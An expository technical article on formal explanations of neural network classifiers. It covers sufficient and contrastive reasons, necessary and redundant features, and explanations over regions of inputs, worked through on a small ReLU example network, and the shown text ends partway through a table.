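# Formal explanations for regions of a neural network's input space

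## Explaining one prediction with a guarantee

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes, such as loan applications into "approve" and "decline", takes a list of numbers and returns a class. People affected by the result or responsible for it often want to know why the network returned that class. A formal explanation is a set of input features whose present values guarantee the same class, whatever values the other features take. A computer program derives a proof of this guarantee from the network's weights. Researchers call the field formal explainable AI, and most of its work deals with one input at a time. Explaining many inputs together raises new questions, but they all build on the definitions for one input.

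### The setting and a small network

Let an input have $n$ features, numbered 1 to $n$, each with the value 0 or 1. The set of all inputs is $\mathbb{F}=\{0,1\}^n$, and a classifier with two classes is a function $f:\mathbb{F}\to\{0,1\}$. This setting and notation follow *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024). The paper restricts features to 0 and 1 for simplicity, but many of its results carry over to real-valued features.

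A feed-forward neural network computes $f$ in layers. Each unit in a layer forms a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)=\max(t,0)$, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A threshold then converts the final output into a class.

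One tiny network will serve as the example throughout. It has four features and a single ReLU unit, and it predicts class 1 exactly when

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2+x_3-2)>0.$$

Feature 4 has weight zero, so it never affects the output. The network outputs 1 when $2x_1+x_2+x_3$ exceeds 2, which happens exactly when $x_1=1$ and at least one of $x_2$ and $x_3$ is 1. In logical notation, $f=x_1\wedge(x_2\vee x_3)$. A network this small doesn't need a formal explanation, but a reader can check every claim about it by hand.

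### Sufficient reasons

Take an input $x$ and a set $S$ of features. Write $\bar S$ for the features outside $S$, and $(x_S;z_{\bar S})$ for the input that agrees with $x$ on $S$ and with some other input $z$ everywhere else. The set $S$ is a sufficient reason for $x$ if

$$\forall z\in\mathbb{F}:\quad f(x_S;z_{\bar S})=f(x).$$

For the input 1110 in the example, {1,2} is a sufficient reason because setting $x_1=x_2=1$ makes the sum at least 3 for any values of $x_3$ and $x_4$. The set {1} is not sufficient, because 1000 also has $x_1=1$ but falls in class 0.

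The set of all features is always a sufficient reason, but an uninformative one. Adding features to a sufficient reason always gives another sufficient reason, so the interesting ones are small. A sufficient reason is minimal if removing any one of its features breaks the guarantee, and smallest if no other sufficient reason for that input has fewer features. Every smallest sufficient reason is minimal, but a minimal one may not be smallest. For example, at 0000 both {1} and {2,3} are minimal, but only {1} is smallest. From here on, "explanation" without further qualification means a minimal sufficient reason.

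Terminology varies. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, calls the set an "abductive explanation" when it is minimal and a "weak" abductive explanation when it may not be. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, use "sufficient reason" only for minimal sets.

The idea comes from the theory of Boolean functions and is older than machine learning. An implicant is a conjunction of conditions that forces a function to be true, and a prime implicant is one that no longer does so if any condition is removed. In the example, the prime implicants for class 1 are $x_1=1\wedge x_2=1$ and $x_1=1\wedge x_3=1$, and those for class 0 are $x_1=0$ and $x_2=0\wedge x_3=0$. Each prime implicant that an input satisfies gives one explanation of that input, consisting of the features in the conjunction. These four conjunctions are enough to explain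 all sixteen inputs.

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, used prime implicants to explain the decisions of a family of probabilistic classifiers. They first compiled each classifier into a decision diagram, a graph of tests on single features that reaches the same decision on every input, and then computed the explanations from the diagram. But the diagram can grow exponentially large. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, avoided compilation by writing the model as a set of constraints and using a solver to check whether those constraints and the chosen feature values together entail the prediction. This works for any model that can be expressed in the solver's language, and they applied it to ReLU networks. Abduction is reasoning from an observation (here,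 the prediction) back to hypotheses that would account for it (here, the feature values).

Darwiche and Hirth illustrate such explanations with a classifier for admissions. It admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and who also have applied before, have a high grade average, or have work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are poor. His admission has two explanations, each sufficient on its own: he passed the exam and had applied before, or he passed the exam and has work experience.

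### Contrastive, necessary and redundant features

A sufficient reason answers the question "why this class?" One can also ask why the network did not return another class. A set $S$ is a contrastive reason for $x$ if changing features in $S$ alone can change the prediction:

$$\exists z\in\mathbb{F}:\quad f(x_{\bar S};z_S)\neq f(x).$$

A feature set $S$ is a sufficient reason if and only if its complement $\bar S$ is not a contrastive reason. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) relates contrastive reasons to the more familiar counterfactual explanations, which are nearby inputs with a different prediction. A contrastive reason specifies which features have to change but not by how much.

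As Marques-Silva sets out, the minimal sufficient reasons are also the minimal "hitting sets" of the minimal contrastive reasons, meaning the minimal sets that share a feature with every one of them. The same holds with the roles exchanged. At 1110, for example, the minimal contrastive reasons are {1} and {2,3}, because setting $x_1$ to 0 changes the class, and so does setting both $x_2$ and $x_3$ to 0. Any sufficient reason must fix at least one feature from each of these sets, since otherwise the change remains possible. The minimal sets that do so are {1,2} and {1,3}, which are the minimal sufficient reasons for 1110.

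Write $\mathrm{suff}(S)$ for "$S$ is a sufficient reason for $x$". Feature $i$ is necessary at $x$ if it belongs to every sufficient reason:

$$\forall S:\quad \mathrm{suff}(S)\rightarrow i\in S.$$

This formula ranges over all $2^n$ sets, but Bassan and colleagues prove that $i$ is necessary exactly when {$i$} is a contrastive reason, which is much simpler to check. If changing feature $i$ alone can change the prediction, then even fixing all the other features does not guarantee the class, so no set without $i$ is a sufficient reason. If changing $i$ alone never changes the prediction, then the set of all other features is a sufficient reason that lacks $i$, so $i$ is not necessary.

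Feature $i$ is redundant at $x$ if it belongs to no minimal sufficient reason. Equivalently, dropping it never does harm:

$$\forall S:\quad \mathrm{suff}(S)\rightarrow \mathrm{suff}(S\setminus\{i\}).$$

Counting features through minimal contrastive reasons identifies the same features as irrelevant. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) notes that a feature that appears in no explanation of one type appears in none of the other.

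The table lists all of this for the example. The value of $x_4$ makes no difference, so eight rows cover the sixteen inputs.

| $(x_1,x_2,x_3)$ | Class | Minimal sufficient reasons | Minimal contrastive reasons | Necessary | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | {1}, {2,3} | {1,2}, {1,3} | none | 4 |
| 001 | 0 | {1} | {1} | 1 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 010 | 0 | {1} | {1} | 1 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 011 | 0 | {1} | {1} | 1 | 2, 3, 4 |
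| 100 | 0 | {2,3} | {2}, {3} | 2, 3 | 1, 4 |
| 101 | 1 | {1,3} | {1}, {3} | 1, 3 | 2, 4 |
| 110 | 1 | {1,2} | {1}, {2} | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| 111 | 1 | {1,2}, {1,3} | {1}, {2,3} | 1 | 4 |

In the row for 000, no feature is necessary, but three of the four appear in some explanation, so a feature can be unnecessary without being redundant. In the row for 100, feature 1 is redundant even though it has the largest weight in the network. The input is in class 0 because $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both 0, and $x_1=1$ contributes nothing to that.

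Redundancy also occurs in models that people usually regard as transparent. Marques-Silva works through a decision tree for tic-tac-toe positions in which one input follows a path of five tests. Someone who reads the path as the explanation would cite all five features, but the input's only minimal sufficient reason has two.

### Finding an explanation

The standard method starts with all $n$ features and tries to drop them one at a time. It drops a feature if the current set would still be a sufficient reason without it, and otherwise keeps the feature for good. After $n$ checks, the remaining set is a minimal sufficient reason.

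A single pass is enough because a sufficient reason stays sufficient when features are added. If removing feature $i$ makes the set insufficient at some stage, then removing it from any later, smaller set would too, so there is no need to try removing $i$ again.

The order in which the method tries the features decides which explanation comes out. Here are two runs on the input 0000.

| Check | Order 1, 2, 3, 4 | Order 4, 3, 2, 1 |
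|---|---|---|
| 1 | {2,3,4} suffices: drop 1 | {1,2,3} suffices: drop 4 |
| 2 | {3,4} fails at 1100: keep 2 | {1,2} suffices: drop 3 |
| 3 | {2,4} fails at 1010: keep 3 | {1} suffices: drop 2 |
| 4 | {2,3} suffices: drop 4 | the empty set fails at 1100: keep 1 |
| Result | {2,3} | {1} |

Both results are correct, and they have no feature in common. The method can reach any explanation an input has if it tries all the features outside that explanation first. But choosing this order requires knowing the explanation beforehand, so it doesn't help the method find a smallest one.

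The checks are the hard part. With four binary features one can try every combination, but with a realistic input this is infeasible, so a verifier does the check. A verifier is a program that either proves a property of a network for all inputs in a set or returns a counterexample. One way to prove such a property is to push ranges of values through the network. To test {1} at 0000, set $x_1=0$ and let the other features range over $[0,1]$. The quantity inside the ReLU then lies between −2 and 0, so the output is always 0 and the class cannot change. To test {2}, set $x_2=0$ instead and let the others vary. The quantity then lies between −2 and 1, so the class could change, and it does at 1010.

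Ranges computed layer by layer tend to come out too wide on deeper networks, so this method can fail to prove something true. Ignatiev and colleagues use an exact encoding instead. For the example it reads

$$2x_1+x_2+x_3-2=t-s,\qquad t\ge 0,\quad s\ge 0,$$

together with a 0/1 switch variable that forces either $t$ or $s$ to be zero. That makes $t$ the output of the ReLU. To test a set $S$ at 0000, one adds an equation for each feature in $S$ and the demand that $t>0$. If a solver for such constraints finds no solution, $S$ is a sufficient reason. If it finds one, the solution is a counterexample.

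Ignatiev and colleagues use a different procedure, based on hitting sets, to find a smallest sufficient reason. For the input 0000, the procedure starts with the empty set as the candidate. The solver returns a counterexample, say 1100, in which features 1 and 2 have changed, so every sufficient reason must contain 1 or 2. The next candidate is a smallest set that meets this condition, say {2}. The solver returns 1010, so every sufficient reason must also contain 1 or 3. The smallest set that meets both conditions is {1}, and the solver finds no counterexample to it. No smaller set can be sufficient, because every sufficient reason must meet both conditions. In the worst case, the number of solver calls is exponential in the number of features $n$, whereas the deletion method needs only $n$ calls.

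### How many explanations one input can have

Some inputs have an enormous number of explanations. Bassan and colleagues show this with a classifier that returns 1 when at least $\lfloor n/2\rfloor$ of the features are 1. A single ReLU unit can compute it. Take the input in which every feature is 1. Holding any $\lfloor n/2\rfloor$ features in place guarantees class 1, and holding one fewer does not, because the rest could all turn to 0. Every set of exactly $\lfloor n/2\rfloor$ features is therefore a minimal sufficient reason, and a smallest one too. There are

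$$\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2\rfloor}=\Theta\!\left(\frac{2^n}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

of them, that is, a number that grows in proportion to $2^n/\sqrt n$. With 20 features that makes 184,756. No classifier on binary features can exceed this count, because no minimal sufficient reason contains another, and a classical theorem of Sperner's caps families of sets with that property at the same number.

Two sets of features can both correctly explain the same prediction of this classifier without sharing a single feature. Each explanation is a true statement about the network, but it doesn't show how many others there are.

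### How this differs from importance scores

The best-known explanation tools produce a score for each feature. LIME samples inputs around the one in question and fits a simple model to the network's answers there. SHAP borrows the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which divides the winnings of a team among its players. To apply it, one needs a value $v(S)$ for each set of features. The usual choice, in the form that *Shapley Revisited* (2025) gives for binary features, is the average of $f$ over all inputs that agree with $x$ on $S$. The score of feature $i$ is then

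$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

the average change in $v$ when feature $i$ joins the set, over all orders in which the features might join. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), these are the only additive scores that satisfy a short list of natural axioms, but computing them exactly means averaging over all $2^n$ sets.

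In the example, the input 1000 is in class 0. With no feature held, the average of $f$ is 3/8, since six of the sixteen inputs are in class 1. Holding $x_1=1$ raises it to 3/4. The formula gives feature 1 a score of 5/24, features 2 and 3 a score of −7/24 each, and feature 4 a score of 0. No explanation contains feature 1, so it is redundant at this input, but its score is not much smaller in magnitude than those of the two features that determine the prediction.

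*The Explanation Game* (2025) treats this sort of mismatch as an example of SHAP scores misleading people. That criticism is fair if someone reads a high score as a sign that the prediction depends on the feature. But the score itself isn't wrong, because it measures how learning that $x_1=1$ affects the likelihood of class 1 on average, and learning this does make class 1 more likely. A sufficient reason concerns the worst case over all inputs, while a score concerns an average, so the two can disagree even when both are computed correctly.

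In practice, computed SHAP scores can also be wrong. In an experiment in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026), an average of 47% of the features that SHAP scores marked as relevant had only zero-weight connections to the network's hidden layer. With uniform averages, the exact score of such a feature is zero, as it is for feature 4, so the error probably comes from estimating the scores from samples. Methods that return sets of features instead of scores, such as Anchors, also rely on sampling. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) compared their verified sets with those of heuristic methods and found that most of the heuristic sets were not sufficient.

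Scores have the advantage of ranking features, whereas a sufficient reason only separates the features it includes from the rest. A sufficient reason also has to hold for every combination of values of the free features, so a single input that would never occur in practice can force an extra feature into it. A partial remedy is to limit the perturbation domain, the set of values over which the free features may vary. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues limit it to a small ball around the input. Suppose the features in the example could take any real value from 0 to 1, and each could move by at most 0.4 from 0000. Then $2x_1+x_2+x_3$ would never exceed 1.6, and the empty set would be a sufficient reason. A smaller perturbation domain allows smaller explanations, but their guarantee covers fewer inputs.

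### The complexity of a question

Complexity theory classifies questions by how the computation needed to answer them grows with the size of the input, which here is the network and its features. For questions about explanations, the pattern of "there is" and "for all" in the question is a good guide to its complexity class.

P contains the yes-or-no questions that some algorithm can answer in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the input. When features are binary, the question of whether a feature is necessary is in P, because an algorithm can flip the feature, run the network again, and compare the two predictions.

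NP contains questions of the form "is there an object that passes a quick test?" Whether a set $S$ is a contrastive reason is such a question, because given a suitable $z$, we can confirm the answer by running the network once.

coNP contains questions of the form "do all objects pass a quick test?" Whether $S$ is a sufficient reason is one of these, and here it is the answer "no" that has a short proof, namely a counterexample.

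The second level of the polynomial hierarchy contains questions that alternate the two patterns. In the class $\Sigma_2^P$, "there is" comes before "for all". An example is whether there is a set of at most $k$ features such that, for all values of the other features, the prediction stays the same. In the class $\Pi_2^P$, "for all" comes before "there is". Redundancy can be put in this form: feature $i$ is redundant if, for every set $S$ and every input that breaks the guarantee of $S\setminus\{i\}$, there is also an input that breaks the guarantee of $S$.

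#P contains counting problems, which ask how many objects pass a quick test. With only $x_1=1$ held in place at 1110, for instance, six of the eight ways to fill in the other features keep the prediction.

P lies inside both NP and coNP, which both lie inside the two classes of the second level. Most researchers believe that each level contains harder problems than the one below it, though nobody has proved it. The classes describe only the worst case. Marques-Silva points out that modern solvers for NP-complete logic problems routinely handle formulas with millions of variables.

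## What it means to explain a region of inputs

A region is a set $R$ of inputs that someone wants to explain together. For example, an auditor of the loan classifier may care more about all the applicants the network declines than about any one of them. The definitions for one input still apply to each member of the region, but combining them in different ways can give different answers about the same network.

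### Kinds of region

The largest region is the whole input space, and Bassan and colleagues call explanations for it global explanations. A claim about this region covers every input the network could receive, including combinations of age, income and debt that no real applicant has.

A predicted class is the set of all inputs that the network assigns to one class, such as "decline". Only the network defines this region, so finding even one member may require a search.

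A box restricts each feature to a range, as in "applicants aged 30 to 40 who earn between 20,000 and 30,000". A ball contains all inputs within some distance of a chosen one, such as all images in which no pixel differs by more than 1% from the same pixel in a given photograph. The ball is also a box if distance means the largest change in any one feature, as in this example, but not if it means the sum of all changes.

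A dataset, such as last year's loan applications, is a finite region whose inputs one can check individually. An input with some features unspecified also defines a region, which contains every way of filling them in. If an applicant withholds her income, the region has one input for each income she might have. With binary features, regions defined this way are the same as boxes, because each feature's range is either a single value or both values.

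### Four questions about a region

Write $\mathrm{suff}(x,S)$ for "$S$ is a sufficient reason for $x$", and for now let the free features take any values at all. Feature $i$ is always present in $R$ if it belongs to every sufficient reason of every input in $R$:

$$\forall x\in R\;\;\forall S:\quad \mathrm{suff}(x,S)\rightarrow i\in S.$$

It makes no difference whether $S$ ranges over all sufficient reasons or only the minimal ones, since every sufficient reason contains a minimal one.

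A set $S$ is a common sufficient set for $R$ if it is a sufficient reason for every input in $R$:

$$\forall x\in R:\quad \mathrm{suff}(x,S).$$

Feature $i$ is redundant throughout $R$ if no minimal sufficient reason of any input in $R$ contains it:

$$\forall x\in R\;\;\forall S:\quad \mathrm{suff}(x,S)\rightarrow \mathrm{suff}(x,S\setminus\{i\}).$$

The remaining question runs in the opposite direction. Take a feature assignment, that is, a set $S$ together with a value for each of its features, and write $a$ for the list of values. Its coverage in $R$ is the set of inputs that it explains:

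$$\{x\in R:\; x_S=a \text{ and } \mathrm{suff}(x,S)\}.$$

The earlier example network predicts class 1 when $x_1=1$ and at least one of $x_2$ and $x_3$ is 1. Six inputs meet this condition. Those that begin 110 have the single explanation {1,2}, those that begin 101 have {1,3}, and those that begin 111 have both explanations. Only feature 1 is in all of these explanations, so the set of always-present features of class 1 is {1}. But {1} is not a sufficient reason for any of the six inputs, because 1000 is in class 0. A common sufficient set has to contain {1,2} to be sufficient at 1100 and {1,3} to be sufficient at 1010, so the smallest one is {1,2,3}.

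The order of the quantifiers matters. Each input in class 1 has a sufficient set of two features as its explanation, but no single set of two features suffices for all of these inputs. To find a common sufficient set, one has to choose the features before knowing which input will come up.

A common sufficient set lists features without values, and each input supplies its own, whereas a feature assignment also fixes the values. In the example, the set {1,2,3} means $x_1=x_2=x_3=1$ at 1110 but $x_1=0$, $x_2=x_3=1$ at 0110. The assignment $x_1=x_2=1$ explains 1100, 1101, 1110 and 1111, while $x_1=1$ alone does not explain any input. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) defines the coverage of an assignment as all the inputs in a given set that match it. For an assignment that guarantees a class, this gives the same inputs as the formula above.

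The table gives the answers for one region of each kind in the example.

| Region | Always-present features | Smallest common sufficient set | Redundant throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole space: all 16 inputs | none | {1,2,3} | 4 |
| Predicted class: the 6 inputs in class 1 | 1 | {1,2,3} | 4 |
| Box: the 8 inputs with $x_1=0$ | none | {1} | 4 |
| Ball: 1110 and the 4 inputs that differ from it in one feature | 1 | {1,2,3} | 4 |
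| Dataset: 0010, 0100 and 0111 | 1 | {1} | 2, 3, 4 |
| Unspecified features: $x_1=x_2=1$, with $x_3$ and $x_4$ unknown | 1 | {1,2} | 4 |

Feature 1 is enough to explain each of the eight inputs in the box, but not every explanation includes it, because {2,3} also explains the input 0000. So a feature can be sufficient for every input in a region without being necessary for all of them.

Adding inputs to a region can only remove features from the set that appears in every explanation, because each new input brings more explanations. It can also only reduce the number of common sufficient sets, meaning sets of features that are sufficient for every input in the region. Bassan and colleagues prove that the whole input space has exactly one minimal common sufficient set.

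### The region and the perturbation domain

So far the free features could take any values. In general they range over a perturbation domain $D$, and $S$ is a sufficient reason for $x$ relative to $D$ if

$$\forall z\in D:\quad z_S=x_S\rightarrow f(z)=f(x).$$

The region contains the inputs to be explained, and the perturbation domain contains the inputs over which each explanation must hold. The two are easy to confuse because either can be a ball. If the region is a ball around a photograph, the task is to explain the predictions for all the images in that ball. If the region is the photograph alone and the perturbation domain is the ball, the task is to explain one prediction, with a guarantee that covers only nearby images.

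*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example with a single input. The classifier has three real-valued features and predicts class 1 when $0<x_1<2$ and $4x_1\ge x_2+x_3$. With no limit on the free features, the only explanation of the input (1,1,1) is {1,2,3}, since a large enough change in any one feature can change the class. If the total change across all features is limited to at most 1, then {1} is sufficient for the same classifier and input, because with $x_1$ fixed at 1, the sum $x_2+x_3$ can't exceed 3, which is below the limit of 4.

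The next table does the same for a region with several inputs. The region is always class 1 of the example network, and only the perturbation domain changes.

| Perturbation domain | Always-present features | Smallest common sufficient set | Redundant throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 1 | {1,2,3} | 4 |
| Inputs where $x_2=1$ only if $x_1=1$ | none | {1,2,3} | 4 |
| Inputs where $x_1=1$ | none | {2,3} | 1, 4 |
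| Class 1 itself | none | the empty set | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

The domain in the second row could arise if feature 1 recorded being a woman and feature 2 recorded pregnancy, a constraint that Cooper and Amgoud use as an example. Then $x_2=1$ implies $x_1=1$, so {2} alone explains 1100, and feature 1 no longer appears in every explanation.

The last row shows why the region and the perturbation domain should not always coincide. Both are class 1 here, and every input in class 1 has the same prediction, so no change within the domain can break a guarantee and the empty set is enough as an explanation. An explanation of a predicted class is informative only if the perturbation domain contains inputs from outside that class.

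Restricting the perturbation domain can make more sets of features sufficient, but some of the new explanations are of doubtful value. Cooper and Amgoud consider a classifier with two binary features that predicts class 1 exactly when the first feature is 0 and ignores the second. They add the constraint that the first feature can be 1 only if the second is too. At the input 00, the second feature alone is then an explanation, because its value of 0 forces the first feature to be 0. Cooper and Amgoud call this explanation logically correct but superfluous, and they use coverage to discard it. There is still a strong case for restricting the domain when some inputs are impossible, since a pregnant man, for example, shouldn't count as a counterexample. But explanations over the restricted domain may reflect how features are related in the world as well as how the network uses them.

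### Inputs with missing values

The region that researchers have worked out in most detail for a practical purpose is the set of inputs that fit an incomplete record. Béjar, Morgado and colleagues (2023), in *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs*, have in mind cases such as a medical test that is expensive or invasive, or a person who prefers not to disclose the family income. They add to each feature's possible values a special value that means "unspecified". A complete input $x$ fits a partial input $z$ if it agrees with $z$ on every specified feature. Let $R_z$ be the region of all such completions. The generalized prediction is the set of classes that occur in it:

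$$T=\{f(x): x\in R_z\}.$$

There may be infinitely many completions, but computing $T$ doesn't require listing them. One solver query per class is enough to check whether any completion falls in that class. If $T$ contains every class, the specified features don't rule out any class, so there is nothing to explain.

Otherwise, an explanation of $z$ is a minimal set $S$ of specified features such that

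$$\forall x\in\mathbb{F}:\quad x_S=z_S\rightarrow f(x)\in T.$$

A contrastive reason is a set of specified features such that changing them, while letting the unspecified features take any values, can lead to a class outside $T$.

Béjar and colleagues illustrate this with a decision tree for dengue fever. The tree uses six measurements and has four classes: dengue probable, dengue likely, non-dengue likely and non-dengue probable. One partial record is missing the count of neutrophils (a type of white blood cell) and the body temperature. The tree classifies some completions of this record as dengue likely and the rest as dengue probable, so $T$ consists of these two classes. One explanation contains the platelet count and the white blood cell count, and the other contains the platelet count and the hematocrit (the proportion of red cells in the blood). Either pair of values guarantees that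 the tree predicts one of the two dengue classes.

The duality between sufficient and contrastive reasons also holds for partial inputs. The minimal contrastive reasons in this record are the platelet count alone, and the white blood cell count together with the hematocrit. Each explanation is a minimal hitting set of these two sets, and each of these sets is a minimal hitting set of the explanations. The deletion method also works for partial inputs. It starts from the specified features instead of all features, and each check looks for an input whose class lies outside $T$. Béjar and colleagues prove that this makes computing an explanation no more complex than for a complete input.

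If $T$ contains only one class, the explanations of $z$ are exactly the minimal common sufficient sets for $R_z$. This holds because a common sufficient set never needs an unspecified feature. If a common sufficient set $S$ contains one, that feature can be dropped, because the region includes every value of the feature and $S$ guarantees the same class for each of them. In the example network, the partial input with $x_1=x_2=1$ and the rest unspecified has {1,2} as its only explanation. The completion 1110 also has the explanation {1,3}, but this relies on the value of $x_3$, which the partial input doesn't specify.

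The two notions differ when $T$ contains several classes. A common sufficient set has to preserve the class of each completion, while an explanation in the sense of Béjar and colleagues only has to keep the prediction within $T$. In the dengue record, the specified measurements don't determine whether dengue is likely or probable, so every common sufficient set must include at least one of the missing measurements.

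That weaker guarantee helps keep explanations short. In an experiment with decision trees for five public datasets, Béjar and colleagues started with the features that the tree tests along one path and required only that the prediction avoid certain unwanted classes. In a tree that classifies animals, two of seven features were enough to rule out "mammal". In a tree that predicts student grades, one of six features guaranteed a grade of at least 14. Some of this reduction probably comes from merging the acceptable classes. Decision trees are also much easier to analyze than neural networks.

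An explanation can also be a box. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) replaces the single value of each feature in an explanation with a set of values, such as an age between 30 and 40 instead of exactly 35. These explanations also have a hitting-set duality with contrastive explanations.

### Aggregated scores and group averages

Two other kinds of summary resemble explanations of a region. One combines the several explanations of a single input. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) describes a loan rule that approves anyone who is over 20 and borrowing for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than 50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets all these conditions has three explanations: age and purpose together, credit score alone, and bank balance alone. Someone who sees only the first can't tell whether the credit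 score mattered.

Biradar and colleagues define three indices that turn the full list of explanations into a score for each feature. The Holler-Packel index counts the explanations that contain the feature. The Deegan-Packel index also counts them, but weights an explanation with $k$ features by $1/k$. The Responsibility index is $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of features in the smallest explanation that contains the feature. They prove that each index is the only one with a certain list of desirable properties.

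At the input 1110 of the example network, with the explanations {1,2} and {1,3}, the scores of features 1 to 4 are as follows.

| Index | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Deegan-Packel | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Feature 1 is the only necessary feature at this input, but it has the same Responsibility score as features 2 and 3. All three indices are computed from the explanations of a single input, so they provide no information about the other inputs in a region.

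The other kind of summary covers many inputs, but it averages their scores. *CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides a dataset into groups called cohorts and explains each cohort by the average importance score of every feature in it. Averaging can hide a feature's importance, as it does with the example network's SHAP scores, which use the same averages $v(S)$ as before. Averaged over all sixteen inputs $x$, $v(S)$ is 3/8 for every $S$, so the differences that make up the scores cancel out and every feature has an average score of zero. Yet features 1, 2 and 3 are in the common sufficient set for the whole space. Averaging absolute values would avoid the cancellation, but it still wouldn't show whether a feature is indispensable at every input or only important at many of them.

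Meng and colleagues also encounter a version of the distinction between region and perturbation domain. If two models agree on every member of a cohort but differ outside it, methods such as SHAP and LIME can give them different scores for the cohort, because these methods may use inputs from outside it. Meng and colleagues consider this a defect and recompute the scores using only samples from the cohort. In a formal explanation of a predicted class, it would be a mistake to consider only inputs in that class, because only inputs outside it can violate the guarantee.

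*Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses "regional" in yet another sense, in which the region is itself the explanation. Its method learns an input region and an output region such that the output tends to fall in the output region when, and only when, the input lies in the input region. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) stays closer to common sufficient sets, but replaces the guarantee for every input with an average probability of keeping the same prediction.

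### Regions that contain no input

When $R$ is empty, every statement that begins "for every $x$ in $R$" is true, because no input could make it false, but it gives no information about the network. Every feature is then both always present and redundant throughout the region, and every set of features, including the empty set, is a common sufficient set.

A region can be empty by accident. In the example network, no input in class 1 has $x_1=0$, but someone might still ask about that region. A verifier that searches it for a counterexample to "feature 4 is always present" will correctly find none, even though feature 4 has no effect on the output. The same happens if a filter removes every record from a dataset, or if the region is a class that the network never predicts.

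With a large network, it may be hard to notice that a set of inputs is empty. Marques-Silva points out that deciding whether a neural network assigns a given class to at least one input is NP-complete, whereas for a decision tree that tests one feature at a time it takes only polynomial time. Researchers usually assume that the set is not empty. Cooper and Amgoud require that at least one input satisfy all their constraints, and Béjar and colleagues assume that the classifier predicts each class for some input. Chen and colleagues, who work with samples, require some samples inside the region they learn and some outside it.

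A tool can't assume that a region chosen by its user contains any inputs. It should first produce one input from the region, and the user can confirm that the input belongs there by running the network once. This input also provides a first check on the tool's answers. Any always-present feature must be necessary at this input, so if the features are binary, changing that feature alone must change the prediction.

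## Features present in every explanation of every input

An auditor might want a list of the features that appear in every explanation of every declined loan application. Computing all those explanations would be impractical, since even one application can have exponentially many. The auditor doesn't need any of them because, as explained earlier, a feature is necessary at an input (it appears in every explanation of that input) exactly when changing that feature alone can change the prediction.

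### The single-feature test

Write $N(x)$ for the set of necessary features at an input $x$, and $x_{i\to v}$ for the input that results from replacing the value of feature $i$ in $x$ with $v$. The test is

$$i\in N(x)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \exists v:\; f(x_{i\to v})\neq f(x).$$

This is the first theorem of Bassan and colleagues. It holds because some set without $i$ is a sufficient reason exactly when the set of all features except $i$ is a sufficient reason.

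The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works, how many classes it has, or how many values a feature can take. Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025) prove the theorem in this generality in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*. The same argument works if the free features are restricted to a perturbation domain, provided $x_{i\to v}$ lies in that domain.

The literature contains two equivalent definitions of a necessary feature. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, define it as a feature that appears in every minimal sufficient reason. *ExplAIner* (2026), which presents a query language for explaining classifiers, requires the feature to be in every sufficient reason, minimal or not.

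With $n$ binary features, $n+1$ runs of the network are enough to find all the necessary features of an input. One run is on the input itself, and the others each change a single feature. For the earlier classifier, which returns 1 when at least half of its 20 features are 1, the input with 20 ones has 184,756 explanations. Changing any one feature leaves 19 ones, so the class stays the same. Twenty-one runs are therefore enough to show that no feature is in every explanation.

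Huang and colleagues also prove that if $S$ is a sufficient reason for $x$ but $S\setminus\{t\}$ is not, then $t$ belongs to every explanation inside $S$. When $S$ contains all the features, this is one direction of the single-feature test. It also means that whenever the deletion method keeps a feature, that feature belongs to every explanation inside the current set. At 0000 in the example network, {2,3,4} is sufficient and {3,4} is not, so every explanation inside {2,3,4} contains feature 2. The explanation {1} doesn't contain feature 2, but it lies outside {2,3,4}.

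### From one input to a region

The always-present features of a region $R$ are the features that pass the test at every input in $R$:

$$N(R)=\bigcap_{x\in R}N(x).$$

From this formula it follows at once that

$$N(R\cup R')=N(R)\cap N(R').$$

To find the features present in every explanation of every input in a large region, one can divide the region into parts, list such features for each part, and keep those that appear on every list. Enlarging a region can remove features from its list but never add any, because the larger region is the union of the original and the added part.

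The formula also implies that a feature that fails the test at one input can't be an always-present feature of any region containing that input. The features that pass at every input in a sample from a region therefore include all of the region's always-present features, and possibly others that fail at an input outside the sample.

In the example network, feature 4 never affects the output, so it fails the test at every input. Leaving it out gives eight inputs of three digits each. The table shows the class of each input and its class after changing each feature alone.

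| Input | Class | Class after changing $x_1$ | Class after changing $x_2$ | Class after changing $x_3$ | $N(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 001 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | {1} |
| 010 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | {1} |
| 011 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | {1} |
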